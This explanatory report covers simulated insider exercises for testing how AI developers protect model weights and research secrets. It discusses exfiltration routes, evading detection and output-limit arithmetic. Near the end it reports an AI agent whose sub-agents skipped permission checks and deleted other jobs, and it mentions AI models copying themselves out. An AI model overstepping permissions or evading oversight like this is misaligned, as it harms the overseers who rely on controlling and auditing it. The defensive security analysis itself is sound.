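# Simulated insider exercises for testing personnel and access controls at AI developers

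## What a simulated insider exercise is and what it can measure

A simulated insider exercise is an authorised test in which someone acts as a malicious or compromised insider would. An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets, which they could misuse. The exercise tests whether such a person could reach what the organisation most needs to protect, and whether anybody would notice. Nuclear plants, airports, banks and police forces have all run similar tests. Developers of advanced AI models have a newer reason to be interested, because most of the cost of a model goes into producing its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

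A report on securing model weights by the US research organisation RAND (2024) examined what a thief would gain. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting data and research. A thief avoids all these costs and can run the stolen model for a fraction of a cent per few hundred words. The company that trained the model can no longer monitor or restrict how the thief uses it.

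### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider are broad. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, so contractors, repair staff and former employees qualify. Four kinds of insider matter for the design of an exercise.

A malicious insider steals or sabotages on purpose, for money, out of grievance or from conviction. A coerced insider acts under threat. A careless insider means no harm but may hold a secure door open for a stranger or lose a storage device. An outsider who has stolen an employee's credentials is not an insider by CISA's definition, but the thief and the employee look the same to the computer systems. Morey Haber of the security vendor BeyondTrust, quoted by Security Magazine, accordingly lists compromised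 insiders alongside malicious and negligent ones.

These kinds overlap. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, described how a foreign intelligence service may begin with a cause the employee already believes in, then ask for small favours that break minor rules. When the employee refuses to go further, the recruiter threatens to expose the earlier favours, and a willing helper becomes a coerced one. A well-resourced service can also train an excellent job candidate and send them to apply, so it doesn't have to recruit an existing employee. An exercise with only a single crude bribe imitates the least sophisticated of these approaches.

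### Why a test from outside misses the threat

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes an external security test as starting outside the organisation's perimeter, usually on the internet. The testers collect public information, look for exposed services and try to get in. An insider already has the access those testers are trying to gain.

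An insider may never need to break in anywhere. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009) point out in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* that correctly set access controls do nothing against a rogue employee who needs the sensitive information for work. The offence lies in the employee's purpose, which leaves few traces.

In a 2021 experiment by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, summarised in its *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024), 150 employees searched a live corporate network for sensitive internal information, collected it and sent it out. One group believed they were serving a government customer. A second had a nearly identical task, but the recipient was a competitor and they were to avoid getting caught. A third had the malicious task and expert knowledge of cyber attack and defence. In the follow-up, MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious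 Insider Threat* (2024), the researchers counted 24 techniques for getting data out and 76 for evading notice. Many of these techniques broke no rules. Many of the exfiltration techniques appeared in the logs, but the researchers had trouble telling malicious use from ordinary work. They also tested nearly six million sequences of suspicious actions to see whether the order of events could reveal a malicious insider, and found 13 that looked useful.

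The participants had consented to monitoring and were playing a part, so the experiment provides evidence only about what defenders would have to notice if an employee stole, not about how many employees would steal. An external test doesn't provide that evidence, even if it finds no way in.

### Two forms of exercise

In the first form, testers receive employee-level access (the accounts, credentials, devices and badge that an ordinary employee in a given role has) and use it to attack systems. This tests permissions, logging, alarms and the people who watch the alarms. The people who play the attacker are called the red team. AI companies also use that term for people who probe a model's behaviour, but here it always means people who test security.

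The second form tests the staff themselves. Testers offer bribes to employees who do not know about the exercise, pose as recruiters, or leave something tempting within reach. This is called an integrity test, and it measures both whether employees take the opportunity and whether they report it. An employee who refuses an offer but does not report it has behaved honestly, but a real recruiter could then approach a colleague. Police forces have used integrity tests on their own officers.

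A related technique came out of SCITE, a research programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Researchers sent staff messages designed to draw a distinctive response from a spy. For example, a hint that certain file searches might attract notice means little to someone who runs them for work, but it may make a spy abruptly stop. This is a way of finding real insiders, whereas an integrity test measures how people respond to an approach.

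An insider exercise differs from a tabletop discussion, in which managers talk through what they would do if an engineer stole the weights. A tabletop discussion can reveal a missing phone number or a disagreement over who decides, but not whether the alarm would go off. Insider exercises are harder to distinguish from ordinary penetration tests, because NIST's guide includes internal tests in which assessors take the identity of a trusted insider. But a penetration test typically looks for technical weaknesses, often with the IT staff's knowledge, and is of little further interest once the testers get in. An insider exercise simulates a particular kind of employee going after a particular asset and scores how the defenders react.

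### Designing one

The design and results of a simulated insider exercise depend on whose job the tester takes over. *Analysis and Detection of Malicious Insiders* (Maybury, Chase and colleagues) describes a workshop on a live MITRE network that simulated three insiders: Pal, an analyst who pried into matters outside his duties; Jill, an application administrator; and Jack, a system administrator out to damage the network. A commercial traffic monitor allowed an analyst to identify Jack within a day, but it never detected Pal or Jill, who did no scanning or unusual downloading. If the workshop had simulated only Jack, it would have overstated how well the monitor detects insiders. Similarly, at an AI developer, simulating a researcher who works with the weights every day would be a quite different test from simulating an engineer who administers the storage.

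Whether the imitated employee works from home seems to matter less. MITRE compared 150 on-site employees from 2018 with its 150 remote ones from 2021 and found that most warning signs applied to both groups, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's revised guide to insider threats, issued on 9 September 2026, covers hybrid and remote work in more detail.

In internal tests as NIST describes them, testers usually start with a general user's access, though they may be given up to an administrator's privileges. A consultant with a week-old account is a poor substitute for an employee, who has colleagues, a work history and a sense of where things are kept. Maloof and Stephens (2007) avoided this problem in *elicit* by using a red team that worked from its own legitimate accounts, following scenarios drawn from public espionage cases.

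Testers may also need a leg-up, meaning access or information that stands in for the time and money a real attacker would have. Nevo suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that testers might get credentials, a description of the security system, and perhaps three "cards" that each count as a way past one hard obstacle, as if the testers had found a software flaw nobody else knew about. His condition was that if the testers then succeed, the company may not object that an attacker without the cards would have failed, since the reason for giving them out is that a capable attacker would not need them.

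**Who knows about the test.** A test of detection has to be covert because, as Nevo points out, a security team that receives reports on the red team's activity will catch it. In NIST's description, senior management knows about the test and approves it while the IT staff do not know, and some organisations appoint a trusted third party who can check whether an alarm comes from the test before anyone launches a response. The few people inside the organisation who know about the test, supervise it and can stop it form the control team. Covert tests are more expensive and take longer, because testers must move slowly to stay hidden, and NIST judges them riskier than open ones.

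In a simulated insider exercise, the control team plants a harmless marker file for the tester to take instead of the real weights. Maybury and colleagues used something similar called a honeytoken, an item with no authorised use, so that any access to it is suspicious. Theirs was a web page listing fictitious intelligence operatives. Honeytokens are bait for real thieves, but a marker file has to behave like the asset it replaces, with the same permissions, logging and size. RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. A small text file saved beside the weights would test whether the tester can get into the folder, but not whether they can move that much data unnoticed. The marker also shouldn't have a special alarm that the real weights lack, because the exercise would then mostly test the alarm.

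Stop conditions belong in the rules of engagement, the written limits of the exercise, which also list targets and forbidden methods. NIST suggests halting once testers reach a set level of access, or when the next step would cause real damage. Stopping just before the damage shows that the harm was possible without causing it. Integrity tests also need a stopping point, and the natural one is when the employee accepts or refuses, before the testers draw anyone further in.

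It is easy to score whether the tester reached the marker. Time to detection, the interval between the tester's first forbidden act and the defenders' noticing it, is harder to score because insiders can do so much without a forbidden act. Maybury and colleagues started the clock when the malicious activity began, then recorded when the insider appeared on a watch list and when the formal alert came. One of their methods put an insider called Pal on the watch list after two days and issued an alert six days later. It took six days to issue an alert for Jack, compared with one day for the traffic monitor. It also put Jill on the watch list 18 days before her suspicious behaviour started, which is hard to count as detection.

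A simulated insider exercise should also measure false alarms. Maloof and Stephens's system flagged simulated insiders on 16 of the 19 days when they acted maliciously, and it flagged an average of 23 of 1,548 users a day. An analyst could look into that many people, but about twenty of them each day had most likely done nothing wrong.

Nevo said there is good evidence that a colleague usually suspects an insider, and that the outcome often depends on whether they report it. An exercise run entirely from a laptop, with nobody sitting near the tester, does not measure whether colleagues would become suspicious or report it. Nevo also wanted red teams to be paid partly by results, including for staying hidden. Some organisations are reassured that they always detect their testers, but testers judged only on getting in have little reason to hide.

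### What the numbers can support

Nevo illustrated the scale of the problem with a small calculation. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98% confident of each that they would not steal the weights. (He doubts that any chief executive could truthfully say so.) If all 50 can read the weights in full, the chance that none of them steals is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

or about 36%; Nevo said about 37%. With 20 people it would be 67%, and with 100 people 13%. To bring the chance of no theft among 50 people up to 90%, the confidence in each would have to be about 99.8%.

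The 98% is an assumption chosen for illustration and has no time span attached. The multiplication also treats the 50 decisions as independent, which they would not be if one recruiter, grievance or ideology reached several people at once. That dependence would raise the chance of no theft, to 98% if all 50 always acted alike. But any thefts would then involve accomplices, who can defeat a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. Nevo's practical lesson, to cut the number of people who can read the weights in full, holds in either case.

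Could an exercise replace the assumed 98% with something measured? Only slowly. Suppose testers make n independent attempts and the defenders catch every one. If the true miss rate, the share of attempts that would go unnoticed in the long run, is m, then the chance of such a clean record is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten simulated insiders are all caught, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 26%. The defenders may be very good, but the result is also compatible with missing one insider in four. Thirty attempts without a miss lower the bound to 9.5%, and lowering it to 2% would take 149. Few organisations could run that many covert exercises, and the attempts would have to be independent. Ten runs by the same tester along the same route provide closer to one run's worth of evidence. Maloof and Stephens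 had two different people carry out three of their five scenarios to see how much personality mattered. This was sensible, but it still gave them only eight runs in all.

A failure of the controls is more informative than a clean result. If one tester reaches the marker unnoticed, a route to it must exist, but no number of clean results can prove that there isn't one.

The same formula applies to integrity tests. If a company secretly offered a bribe to each of its 50 people with access and all 50 refused, the 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate would be 5.8% per offer. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of all 50 refusing in any round. The test would also measure only their response to a single staged offer from a stranger, whereas the recruiter Nevo describes has months to work and may be holding a relative captive.

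## RAND's proposal for testers with employee credentials

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights lists tests that developers should run on their own defences, several of which put the testers in an employee's place. The tests are part of a scale of five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level has a class of attacker to stop and a benchmark, which is a list of the minimum measures that would probably stop that class. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional hackers who attack opportunistically or with moderate effort. SL3 adds crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

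To build the benchmarks, the RAND team listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. It asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. A measure against an attack usually went into the benchmark for the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 for that attack. The team then revised the lists over several rounds of consultation. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked for AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

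This method produces informed opinion about what a company would need. It did not include testing the measures, so the benchmarks are not evidence that insider tests catch thieves. RAND acknowledges this and describes the levels as a way to calibrate security efforts, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk and largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2, but they were deeply divided over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most demanding insider tests therefore belong to the levels the experts agreed on least.

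### Staff drills at SL2

At SL1, the company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. SL2 adds a penetration test by an accredited outside firm, which must take place before the company considers the system secure. The security team also tests employees with phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file, and with other tactics available to opportunistic attackers. These drills are meant to find and educate employees who don't follow the security policy.

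These drills test for careless insiders, so a company could do well in every one without learning what a dishonest engineer could steal. RAND leaves malicious insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it notes that they are one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

SL2 includes measures that make later insider tests possible. The company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, tracks copies of them, and logs every sensitive interaction in a store that nobody can edit. Without such a log, a control team could not reliably measure the time to detection, because a tester with an employee's privileges might be able to delete the evidence.

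### The outside team at SL3

Serious insider exercises begin at SL3, where RAND asks for an elite outside team with enough money to carry out complicated attacks. Its members would commonly come from groups such as Google's Project Zero, which searches for unknown software flaws. The company would show them the system's design and code and give them employee credentials "to be able to test insider threats". It would also grant any further access they request if that would let them test a different part of the system. RAND wants them to focus especially on the software through which people use the weights and on the login system that guards it.

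RAND doesn't specify whose credentials the testers should receive, but its limits on access at SL3 suggest several candidates. No more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, no more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. A tester in each role would face a different obstacle:

- A researcher with limited output would try to get around the limit.
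- A researcher on the isolated network would try to carry a storage device in and out of the room.
- An employee who can make copies would ask for an unjustified one. RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy, so this would test whether they check the reason for the request.

A fourth candidate is an engineer who maintains the software around the weights. At least two people must approve any change to that code, and RAND warns about features that let someone force a change through without approval. A tester with the engineer's account could try to force through a harmless edit.

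A tester using the researcher's account may not need a sophisticated attack. RAND's SL3 benchmark bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. But some tools that look harmless also expose the weights. For example, a program can collect all of them by repeatedly calling a function that returns one at a time. RAND adds that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, give users full access to the weights. Testers should probably try those tools first, since an insider would already know about them.

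SL3 also covers the reporting of suspicious activity. RAND wants clear guidelines for employees and says the security team should preferably stage attacks to check whether employees report them. These tests are optional, and the in-house team runs them, not the outside one. In the SL2 drills, an employee who ignores a phishing message has followed the policy, but in these tests an employee who turns down a suspicious offer must also report it to pass.

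RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That falls short of Nevo's claim that somebody usually suspects, but the true share may be higher, since colleagues don't always admit afterwards that they noticed something. A staged approach tests whether people report such suspicions.

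Testers who know the whole security design are poorly suited to testing one of RAND's SL3 measures, honeypots. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, although many of its experts thought honeypots ineffective. These testers would know where the honeypots are, but most employees would not. The company could split the team, so that one tester studies the design while another works with only what an ordinary employee would know.

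### Testing each layer alone

SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Under RAND's rule, the testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the system's security counts as having failed.

This is stricter than the usual way of scoring a test. Suppose a company limits how much data researchers can take out of the weight server, and separately blocks large uploads from its network. A tester with a researcher's account gets past the output limit, but the network block stops the upload. Under RAND's rule, the company has failed, because only the network block is left and the next attacker may already know a way past it. Many companies would instead report that their defences had worked, since no weights left the network.

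Testing layers separately also reveals more in the same number of attempts. Suppose each of two layers lets a capable tester through one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated. An attack on both would succeed one time in a hundred, so the company could watch dozens of attacks fail without learning that either layer was weak. Attacks on one layer would reveal its weakness after about ten attempts.

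The same is true of clean records. By the formula that bounds a miss rate, 30 failed attacks on a layer give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on its failure rate. If both layers have that record, the bound on both failing together is

0.095 × 0.095 ≈ 0.009

or 0.9%, with roughly 90% confidence because both bounds have to hold. That takes 60 attempts. Testers who only attacked the whole system would need about 250 clean attempts to support the same claim.

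The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, and an insider is well placed to break that independence. If one administrator runs both the output limit and the network block, that person can switch off both, however well each works against an outsider. Testers with employee credentials can look for accounts that control more than one layer, which testers attacking from outside may never find.

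RAND's rule means the company has to help testers past the outer layer so that they can attack only the inner one.

### Nevo's conditions for a useful test

RAND's SL3 list covers who the testers are and what they may see. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo added conditions on how to run the test. He argued that nobody can prove from first principles that a system is secure, and that a single wrong line of code can defeat its other protections, so one of the best checks is to have highly skilled people try to steal the weights. He also warned that a poor test may be worse than none, because managers trust the result. He gave the exaggerated example of a company that hires someone to attack it for half an hour and then feels safe from Russia for five years.

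Nevo's main condition is that testers reasonably imitate the attacker the company fears. They need talent, time, money and a mix of skills, because real thieves may combine hacking with burglary and recruiting insiders. They also need permission to attempt break-ins and approach employees, within moral limits.

No company can pay for a realistic imitation of an attacker at the highest security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker at SL5 to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If "years" means two, that is 2,000 person-years of work. Ten testers working for three months would put in 2.5. Giving the testers credentials, design documents and Nevo's "cards", each of which counts as a way past one hard obstacle, makes up part of the difference.

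The chance of theft is the chance that an attacker gets past an obstacle multiplied by the chance that the attacker then reaches the weights. An exercise in which testers use a card to pass the obstacle measures only the second. The first depends on the attacker's resources, and for a strong state it may be close to one. Nevo would not be surprised if China held dozens or hundreds of unpublished software flaws, since its rules require researchers with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government. Managers who dismiss a success because the testers used a card instead of breaking through the obstacle are disputing how strong the attacker is, and the company took a position on that when it chose which level to defend at.

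The objection is fair if the leg-up was too generous for the attacker being simulated. A company that only wants to stop opportunists learns little from testers with three cards. The control team can prevent most such arguments by stating in the rules of engagement, before the exercise starts, which obstacle each leg-up lets testers skip and why the attacker could overcome it. European tests of banks also use leg-ups.

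The number of cards also affects how much the exercise tests. Nevo gave three as an illustration and didn't tie the number to a Security Level. If each card took the testers past a whole layer, three would get them past both layers at SL3, leaving nothing to test. One of four layers would remain at SL4, and five of eight at SL5. Testers also need to record which layers they passed with a card, because the exercise provides no evidence about those layers.

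Nevo also wants the test to be covert and the testers' pay to depend partly on staying hidden. This bonus is in tension with RAND's advice to give testers any access they ask for, because it gives them a reason to ask for the access that makes success easiest. The company could reduce the bonus for each leg-up the testers use, or let the control team decide which requests to grant.

Nevo thinks a company needs a third-party team if it wants governments or the public to rely on the result, because its own employees have an interest in reporting that it is secure. RAND's SL3 team is a third party, but the company still chooses and pays the testers, so they have some reason not to embarrass it.

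### How much could leave through legitimate accounts

SL3 has one measure that lends itself to a worked example. RAND suggests letting approved researchers run whatever code they like on the weights, on a secure server that limits how much data comes out. In its illustration, the model takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), each researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, and no more than 50 accounts have this quota. A researcher who spent the whole quota on copying weights would need

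1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per month = 1,000 months

or about 83 years, by which time the model would be worthless.

However, a thief may not need the whole model. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which takes a quarter of the space if the company stores its weights in 16 bits. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which are active at a time, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would leave a thief needing only a sixteenth of the original data, or about 63 GB. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

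A thief who takes a tenth needs 100 GB. All 50 accounts together can remove 50 GB a month, so the theft would take two months. One person who had gained control of the accounts could do this alone.

RAND also suggests limiting the total output from all accounts to less than 1% of the weights a year. For this model, that is 10 GB, and the theft would take at least 100 years. But this limit conflicts with RAND's example quota for each researcher if researchers use their quotas. One researcher taking out 1 GB a month would reach the company-wide limit in ten months, and 50 would take out 600 GB in a year, sixty times the limit. A company that adopted the quota without the total limit would have a far weaker defence than it thought.

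The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 contain their own figures. This is what each limit would mean for the same model if a thief could use all the permitted output:

| Limit | Permitted output | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 quota, one account | 1 GB a month | 100 months |
| SL3 quota, 50 accounts | 50 GB a month | 2 months |
| SL3 total, 1% of the weights a year | 10 GB a year | 10 years |
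| SL4 total, 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB a year | 2 years |
| SL5 isolated network, all routes | 50 GB a month | 2 months |

The SL4 limit looks looser than the SL3 total, but it covers every connection to the outside, including the ones that serve customers. RAND wants hardware to enforce it, for example cables that can't carry more. The SL5 figure is a fixed number of gigabytes regardless of the model's size. For a model of only 1 terabyte, it would give little protection by itself, and the defence would depend on the rule that several people must review and approve anything that leaves.

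Testers with researchers' accounts should first find out which limit the system enforces. They could take out marker data through several accounts at once, keeping each just under its quota, to see whether the system adds up the total across accounts. They could also ask for a larger quota or an extra account, since a limit of 50 accounts fails if someone agrees to create a 51st. To avoid spending months on this, the control team could scale down the quotas and the total limit for the test accounts, provided that the same software counts the data and sends the alarm.

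Some of RAND's experts thought output limits would be extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate work. An exercise can address part of that dispute at a particular company by testing whether the limits stop a determined employee. The harm to legitimate work would have to be measured from records of researchers' normal usage.

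### Tests from inside the vault at SL4 and SL5

At SL4, RAND describes a team that starts at the server or secure environment holding the weights and searches for ways to get information out. Software in the same environment also repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an internet address, a technique some practitioners call blue-dye testing. The software can check known routes continuously, but people are more likely to think of new ones. Physical red-teaming covers the protected area, and RAND wants testers with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

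Two SL4 controls specifically need insider tests. RAND requires guarding that prevents one or two people from physically reaching the weights without further approval. Only a test with two cooperating employees would check this control fully. RAND also calls for a delay (for example, at least 24 hours) before any change to the software around the weights takes effect, so that colleagues can spot a malicious change. Testers could submit a suspicious but harmless change late in the evening and see whether anyone objects before the delay ends.

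RAND's SL4 rules prohibit any third-party access to the weights or the protected environment, which would keep out the independent team that Nevo recommends for this testing. The company could have its own staff run the tests from inside, or build a replica with a marker file for the outside team. The replica would have to match the original closely, since the flaw might lie in a difference between the two.

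RAND includes "occasional employee integrity testing" at SL4 but does not describe a test. It says only that the predictive reliability of the different approaches is unclear but that at least some forms of testing have deterred misconduct. The term might mean a staged bribe, but employers also use it for written questionnaires about honesty. A company could therefore satisfy RAND's wording with a questionnaire that does not show how employees respond to a recruiter.

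A staged bribe can predict who would accept a real one only if employees don't recognise it as a test, but such tests deter employees only if they know the tests happen. The company could meet both conditions by announcing that it runs tests without giving dates, though employees would then wonder about every unusual approach. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND doesn't say whether the experts had integrity tests in mind, but secret bribe offers from one's own employer would be an obvious example.

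The SL5 benchmark includes everything from the lower levels but adds no new test of insiders. Its additions mostly restrict what an insider can do. Nobody, however senior, works on the system alone, armed guards protect the area, and staff inspect every device on the isolated network frequently, for example weekly. The benchmark also includes bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten or extort. This is its most direct protection against coerced insiders, whom an integrity test that offers a bribe would not detect.

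When access is supervised, a tester acting alone would mostly test whether the supervisor pays attention, so a more demanding exercise has two or more people working together. RAND says SL5 is not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Most of these tests are designed around the theft of a large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. These are valuable to a thief because they reduce the cost of training. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

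Technical knowledge exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. It can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, so output limits do little to protect it. A 1 GB monthly quota would make stealing a terabyte take decades, but it would still let someone take thousands of technical documents each month.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways of obtaining this knowledge. The experts they consulted rated recruitment and other human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Many leaks would not involve a recruiter, because employees give things away in casual conversations, conference talks and social settings. An exercise that sends testers after a marker file would therefore miss some of the easiest routes. Testers posing as friendly researchers at a conference would be closer to the real threat, but they might collect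 real secrets, and the rules of engagement would have to specify how to handle them.

The five proposed insight security levels parallel the levels for weights. Formal insider threat programmes appear at the third level, and the two highest include vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. The main principle is compartmentalisation, meaning that few people know the whole of a secret. Testers could check this by using an ordinary researcher's account to see how much of a planted, fictitious technique they could piece together from different teams' documents.

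A company may choose different levels for the two kinds of asset, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. An insider exercise on the weights would then give little evidence of whether the company can keep its methods secret.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into something companies can build. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project includes decision-makers from AI companies, has a working group on personnel security, and aims to let developers in the United States reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, similarly proposes a national programme with personnel security as one of its five needs.

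The standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the task force's first draft, version 0.1, from March 2026. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Its acknowledged contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels according to their access. Vetting runs from basic checks at the first level to interviews with the employee and referees at the fourth and fifth. Monitoring also increases by level, from periodic criminal record checks to intensive observation of what people do in the most restricted systems. Only employees at the fifth level may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be at the fifth level.

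The draft's overview of personnel measures lists these controls and obligations after employment, but no tests of whether they work. Outsiders would find such tests hard to run. A visiting red team would not have fifth-level clearance, so its members would be escorted everywhere and could not behave like trusted employees. The testers would probably have to be people who already hold the clearance. One of them could send a colleague a plausible but unjustified request for an operation on a marker file, to see whether the second approver reads it or simply signs. Testers could also request an unjustified data transfer. The draft limits bandwidth out of the area that holds the weights and calls for larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media, so an insider who got a false transfer approved would not need to beat the bandwidth limit.

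Thiergart and colleagues justify the two-person rule partly by the limits of vetting. They describe their sensitivity levels as the closest a private company could feasibly come to government clearances, but leave open whether that is enough. Companies may need classified contracts, information from governments or new legal powers to vet people adequately against a state's intelligence service. The draft also treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. It has no measures specific to them yet, though many of its defences against states would also apply.

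## What AI developers and AI laws say about insider testing

In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan to have outside red teams and penetration testers simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders. The company also planned to plant fake model weights as honeypots, test its physical security and set up an insider threat programme that encourages employees to report risks. It had just revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks, and the plan is still on the page where it logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

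The plan described safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protection Anthropic gives to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic called the plan non-binding and didn't specify whose access the testers would have, how often they would test or who would see the results. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the simulations took place in the log's later entries, which run to May 2026.

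### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covers

In May 2025, a footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to cover fewer insiders. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The footnote excludes sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so an insider no longer has to be both to fall outside the standard. The standard now excludes, for example, a junior employee blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service and a sophisticated insider who steals out of grievance. Anthropic described the revision as minor.

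In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it excludes a skilled hacker who neither has nor can request that access.

The ASL-3 standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark does cover disgruntled employees. If testers used an Anthropic researcher's account to reach a marker file, the company could truthfully say that ASL-3 does not cover such an attack, but it would still have learned that a route to the weights exists.

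The February report also lists ten controls that protect the weights. Four of them mainly make stolen credentials less useful: hardware login keys, a list of approved devices, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, and a rule that rejects requests from outside approved network locations. A dishonest employee already has the key, the laptop and the network connection, so a tester with employee-level access would pass all four without breaking a rule. The other six would do most of the work against an insider:

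- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems
- approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to the weights
- a ban on unapproved software on employees' devices
- a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter
- separation between more and less sensitive networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity

The approval rule depends most on human judgement, so the company can learn more about it from a test than from reading its own configuration files.

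Anthropic kept the same exclusions in its second risk report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, the company said that no frontier AI developer can currently defend against sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It expects defence to get harder, because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers close off ways of copying a model's abilities through its public service. Anthropic again published its list of ten controls, but it redacted its caveats on six and didn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval rule has a known weakness.

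### Contractors and unmonitored agents

CISA's definition of insiders includes contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors at firms that label its data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software call a model directly. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The access was possible for several weeks, including about two weeks for Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

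Ninety minutes is a fast response, but detection may have taken weeks. Anthropic found out from an outside tip, so the incident is also no evidence that its own monitoring would have caught them.

A red team that only imitated researchers would have missed this route. The omission is serious because, according to rud.is, roughly 50,000 people did this kind of work for Anthropic's vendors between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them. The contractors had no access to the weights, but a recruiter looking for a first foothold would have had a thousand times as many people to approach. RAND would let only 50 people work directly with the weights at SL3.

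The second incident described on rud.is involved no bad intent. An employee gave an AI agent (a model that works on its own) an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI or the new agents, so the company noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

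A malicious employee exploiting the same blind spot would have avoided deleting anything. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, although its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees on sensitive clusters. A tester in an insider exercise needs the AI agents that go with the job as well as the accounts and the badge, because those agents are some of the most powerful tools an insider has.

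### Anthropic's plans for more capable models

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One of the company's own goals, for when AI can automate AI research, is to log all critical development work in one place and use AI to search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets on which it will grade its progress, not as firm commitments.

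The plan for that stage includes red-teaming to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and red-teaming to test Anthropic's methods for auditing its models. Neither puts a tester in an employee's place, although the logging system is an obvious candidate for such a test. Simulated insiders would show how many guilty people the system catches compared with how many innocent people it flags.

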